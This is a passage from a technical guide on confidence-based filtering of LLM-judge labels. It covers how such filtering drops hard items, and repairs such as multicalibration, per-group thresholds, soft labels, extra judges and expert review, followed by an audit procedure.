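|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 437 (120) | 13% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Recalibrate each group, same threshold | 0 | 0% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Keep hard items at the easy items' rate of 40% | 1,213 (400) | 30% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Give each kept hard label a weight of 2.8 | 437 (120) | 30% | 8.8% | 0 |
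| Keep hard labels only if an independent second judge agrees | 238 (48) | 8% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Expert corrects the kept hard labels | 437 (0) | 13% | 0.6% | 437 |
| Same, then a weight of 2.8 | 437 (0) | 30% | 0.5% | 437 |
| Expert also labels 776 dropped hard items | 1,213 (0) | 30% | 0.5% | 1,213 |

Without an expert, no repair can restore the hard items' share without at least doubling the error rate, and those that lower the error rate lose hard items. If 40% of the hard items are kept, 33% of their labels are wrong. The least certain of these labels have a 61% chance of being right, so by Chow's rule, keeping 40% makes sense if losing a hard item is at least 4.1 times as bad as losing an easy one.

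An expert would find the most errors by checking the 437 kept hard labels, which contain about 120 of the 141 errors. Checking 437 kept labels at random would find about 19 errors, and checking the 437 with the lowest confidence would find about 36. Once the expert has corrected the hard labels, they can be given extra weight without also giving extra weight to mistakes.

### Recalibrating each group

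Recalibrating each difficulty group separately can correct errors that a single curve can't, but items usually belong to several groups at once. For example, a hard question may be about medicine and also need arithmetic. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to match accuracy in every group on a list, at every level of confidence, even if the groups overlap.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. Their basic procedure uses a modest set of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong:

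1. Round all confidence values to a fixed grid.
2. For each group and confidence level, multiply the share of items there by the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy.
3. Find the combination with the largest result and shift the confidence of those items to match their accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen limit.

In the worked example, this would change 90.5% to about 68% for hard items and 98% for easy ones. Each correction reduces the squared error of the confidence values, apart from small rounding losses. But a group may contain only a few checked answers at a given confidence level, and the procedure can then fit noise in those answers. The usual limit on error is also looser for small groups, because it divides the permitted error by the group's share of the data. A group with 5% of the items is allowed up to twenty times the squared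 error permitted for the whole set, so a team that cares about a rare kind of hard item should check those items directly.

The groups have to be recognisable in unlabelled items, or the team can't apply the corrections. Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions by similarity of meaning, and by a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about them. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it had considered several plausible answers. In one example, a score already calibrated by topic gave 87 answers about computer security a confidence of 70% to 80%. Overall, mean confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%, but accuracy was only 50% where the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% for the rest.

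Adding these groups reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions, compared with calibrating by topic alone. Unlike a single increasing curve, such corrections can reorder the labels and so improve what a filter keeps.

They can also remove the hard items altogether, as the table shows. A lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a better filter. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that chooses between given options. The largest had a higher calibration error than the smallest, but it was the best of the three at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. When each model dropped its least confident 20% of hard decisions, the largest was right on 94.7% of the rest and the smallest on 92.5%.

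### Thresholds and weights for hard items

A team can also leave the confidence values alone and set a different threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions. They chose the thresholds using questions with known answers, aiming for no more than 10% errors among accepted answers. Easy, medium and hard items were equally common in those questions, but half of the test questions were hard.

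The table shows how often the error rate went over 10%. Difficulty comes from the model's own confidence in the first two columns of results and from a different model in the last two, which is the fairer test.

| Model | One threshold | Threshold per group | One threshold, difficulty from another model | Threshold per group, difficulty from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
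| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Separate thresholds protect accuracy when the mix of items changes, but they reduce the share of questions a model answers. A stricter version of the method, which aims to keep every group within the limit at once, cut that share from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, these models could answer almost nothing within a 10% limit.

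Setting a threshold for each group also takes enough checked labels in each. If n checked labels contain no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 29 error-free labels to bring this rate below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new dataset, 25 checked examples weren't enough to accept any answers. With 50, the model could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500, 70%.

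Weighting is simpler because it needs no new threshold. Each kept hard label counts 2.8 times in training, including the 120 wrong ones, and the student still sees only 437 different hard items. How much weight the hard items need is uncertain. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) varied the share of hard examples in training data for translation systems that had to use prescribed terms. With the amount of data held fixed, the share of terms the systems got right rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. A training set that was one quarter hard gave 71% of that gain, so restoring part of the lost share may be enough. However, these hard examples had passed the same quality checks as the easy ones, which hard weak labels generally wouldn't.

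Weighting labels by how hard the student finds them carries a further risk, because an item can look hard when its label is wrong. *LiLAW* (2025) learns separate weights for easy, moderate and hard training examples. The examples with the largest "hard" weights turned out to be mislabelled, and the model was increasingly confident in their true class. Difficulty for this purpose should therefore be measured by something other than the training loss.

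### Soft labels instead of a cutoff

A *soft label* gives the student a probability to match instead of a single answer. For a question with two options, if the judge gives its answer a probability p and the student gives it s, the loss is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s),

which is smallest when s = p. The team can then keep all 10,000 items, because a doubtful label teaches the student to be doubtful.

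Soft labels remove the threshold, but hard items still lose influence. If the student starts undecided, each label pulls it towards the judge's answer in proportion to p − 0.5. In the worked example, hard items are 30% of the data but supply only about 10% of the total pull when the soft labels are well calibrated. With the original judge's confidence they supply about 24%, but the student would learn to be about 74% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, so each group still needs to be calibrated.

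According to the survey *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), soft labels generally lead to better accuracy, calibration and robustness than hard ones, but it is difficult to obtain a good confidence value for every example. When there are more than two options, the judge's second choice may also help. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) argues that extra information can improve a label even if it concerns only the classes the judge didn't choose. For example, a judge that labels a photograph "dog" could add that "wolf" is far more likely than "car", without saying how sure it is of "dog".

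Cutoffs also distort statistics that researchers calculate from labels. Suppose a classifier gives half of a set of posts a 90% probability of being hostile and the other half 20%, and both figures are accurate. With a 50% cutoff, the first half is labelled hostile and the second half is not. If truly hostile posts get 10 more replies than others on average, the two halves differ by an average of only (0.9 − 0.2) × 10 = 7 replies. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) derives the general formula for this shrinkage. If the scores are calibrated, a team can use the formula to calculate the shrinkage from unlabelled data before its analysis.

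A student model needs low-confidence examples to learn to state its own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to report how consistent its answers were. A filter had removed the low-confidence examples, so nearly all of the 1,107 training items had a target of 95%, and the model learned to report high confidence in everything. When the training set instead had 729 items with a target of 5% and 963 with a target of 95%, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, although it learned only the two extremes.

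### Adding judges

Requiring a second judge to agree before the team keeps a hard label should let fewer wrong labels through. In the worked example, a second judge of the same ability with independent evidence would reduce the error rate among the kept hard labels from 27% to 20%, but it would also remove almost half of the labels.

Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters using a standard formula from survey statistics. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation r, the judges provide about as much information as

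n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. If the second judge in the worked example shared errors to that degree, and equally at every level of confidence, 25% of the kept hard labels would still be wrong.

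Unanimous agreement doesn't prove an answer is right either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one dataset, the models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. The whole panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, and shared difficulty explained little of that gap. Many of these items were ambiguous even to people, so the error rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

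A team that adds judges should therefore look for ones that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, and that adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading models, because the small judges were less accurate. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to choose the voting rule. When they tried this on eight datasets about factual accuracy, simple majority voting came out best on all of them.

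A filter can use agreement as well as confidence. *TRAE* (2026) had several agents label company reports on environmental and social matters. Confidence was best calibrated when all the agents agreed and the confidence threshold was 0.90, though fewer labels passed. The rest went to further reasoning or to experts.

### Sending hard items to experts

Most teams that use experts send them the items on which the model is least confident. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, cites earlier work in which this practice cut labelling costs by 50% to 96%. *HyPAC* (2026) adds a guarantee. It sends an item to an expert if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Using items with known answers, it sets the highest threshold that keeps the estimated upper limit on errors below a target. The guarantee covers the whole set, so the error rate could still be high among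 the hard items that never reach the expert.

A stronger model can sometimes take the expert's place. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a choice and a confidence value. Passing its low-confidence items to a larger language model gave results at least as good as using the larger model for everything, at a quarter to half the cost. But this safeguard failed on one task, judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. Jev was right on only 38% of the items where its confidence was at least 90%, barely above the 37% base rate, and those items would not have been passed to the larger model.

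Sending experts only the low-confidence labels misses confident errors. A better plan is to give them a sample of hard items whose labels passed the filter, to remove errors, and a sample of hard items that the filter dropped, to restore coverage. Under an extension of Chow's rule, an item is worth reviewing when R, the loss from reviewing it, is less than both D, the loss from dropping it, and (1 − p) × W, the expected loss from keeping its label. Here p is the label's true chance of being right and W is the loss from a wrong label. Suppose that R is 2, W is 10.5, and D is 1 for easy items and 4 for hard ones. The team should then never review an easy item, because dropping it loses less. It should review a hard item whenever p is below 81%, which covers more than 99% of the hard items in the example.

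*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, estimates the cost of review from the reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of a mistake from the customers a company would lose. The second estimate leaves out harm to anybody who isn't a customer, so a team labelling dangerous requests would need a different one.

How items are shown to the experts also matters, because someone who sees a model's label first may be inclined to accept it. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows its reviewers two conflicting answers from different models. When the models agree, the expert can label the item without seeing their answer.

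### An audit

Before training, the team should finalize its difficulty groups, using evidence other than the judge's own answers, and write down the highest error rate and lowest coverage it will accept in each group. It can then check the filter in four steps.

1. **Report coverage for each group.** This needs no answers. The result may be surprising. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), the most confident tenth of models' worked solutions contained more from problems that the models rarely solved (22%) than from problems they always solved (16%).
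2. **Check a sample of kept labels from each group.** A random sample of 300 kept labels from the worked example would contain about 13 errors, for a reassuring error rate of 4.3%. Only about 40 of the 300 would be hard, which is too few to measure their error rate to within 10 points. With 150 labels from each group, the team would find about one error among the easy labels and 41 among the hard ones.
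3. **Check a sample of dropped labels from each group.** In the worked example, 83% of the dropped easy labels and 58% of the dropped hard ones are right, compared with 99% and 73% of the kept ones. The difference within each group shows how much the filter's choice is worth there.
4. **Train the student and test it on hard items with trusted answers.** The team should keep these items out of training and out of every earlier step. It also needs students trained on other selections for comparison. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares each filter with the random removal of the same number of examples, which separates the effect of choosing well from the effect of having less data. A second comparison should use a random selection with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did for chess.

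The pattern of results shows which repair to try.

| What the audit finds | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors overall, but many among the kept hard labels | Confidence is too high on hard items | Have an expert check the kept hard labels |
| Few errors in any group, but almost no hard labels | The filter has lost the hard items | Have an expert label some, or accept a lower threshold for them |
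| Kept and dropped labels in a group are about equally accurate | Confidence carries no information there | Use another confidence signal for that group |
| The student beats the comparison with the same mix of difficulty, but not the plain random one | Losing hard items has cancelled the gain from better labels | Restore hard items, with more weight if their labels are clean |
| The student repeats the judge's mistakes more often than a student trained on correct labels | It has learned the judge's errors | Correct the labels in that group |

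The last comparison requires hard test items that the judge has also answered. On two-option questions, any two wrong answers match, so repeating a mistake means little without the comparison. The team should rerun the audit whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the source of the items.

### When there are no trusted answers

Without trusted answers, a team can still measure coverage and disagreement but not accuracy. Disagreement sets a minimum error rate, because when two judges give different answers, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the hard items, their average error rate on the hard items is at least 15%. High agreement doesn't rule out a high error rate, since both judges may be making the same mistake.

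It is usually worth creating a few trusted answers. Two experts can label 50 or 100 hard items independently, then discuss their disagreements. Some tasks are hard to do but can still be checked, for example by running a program against tests. For others, such as forecasts, the answer arrives later. Fedorova and colleagues suggest versions of multicalibration that update as such results come in. They also cautiously mention using a stronger model to supply the missing answers. The stronger model may make the same mistakes as the judge, so the team should have people check some of its answers on hard items, including some that match the judge's.

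It takes less work to test a filter by planting known errors. Qu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of their training pairs, so they could calculate the true accuracy of the labels that passed at each threshold. If a filter misses planted errors, it probably misses others. Catching them is weaker evidence that the filter works, because random swaps are easier to detect than the errors a judge makes consistently on one kind of question.

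If even experts can't settle the hard items, the team should report the error rate for that group as unknown instead of using the rate for the whole set. If those items are also high-stakes, the team shouldn't rely on a confidence threshold alone to choose which of their labels the student learns from.
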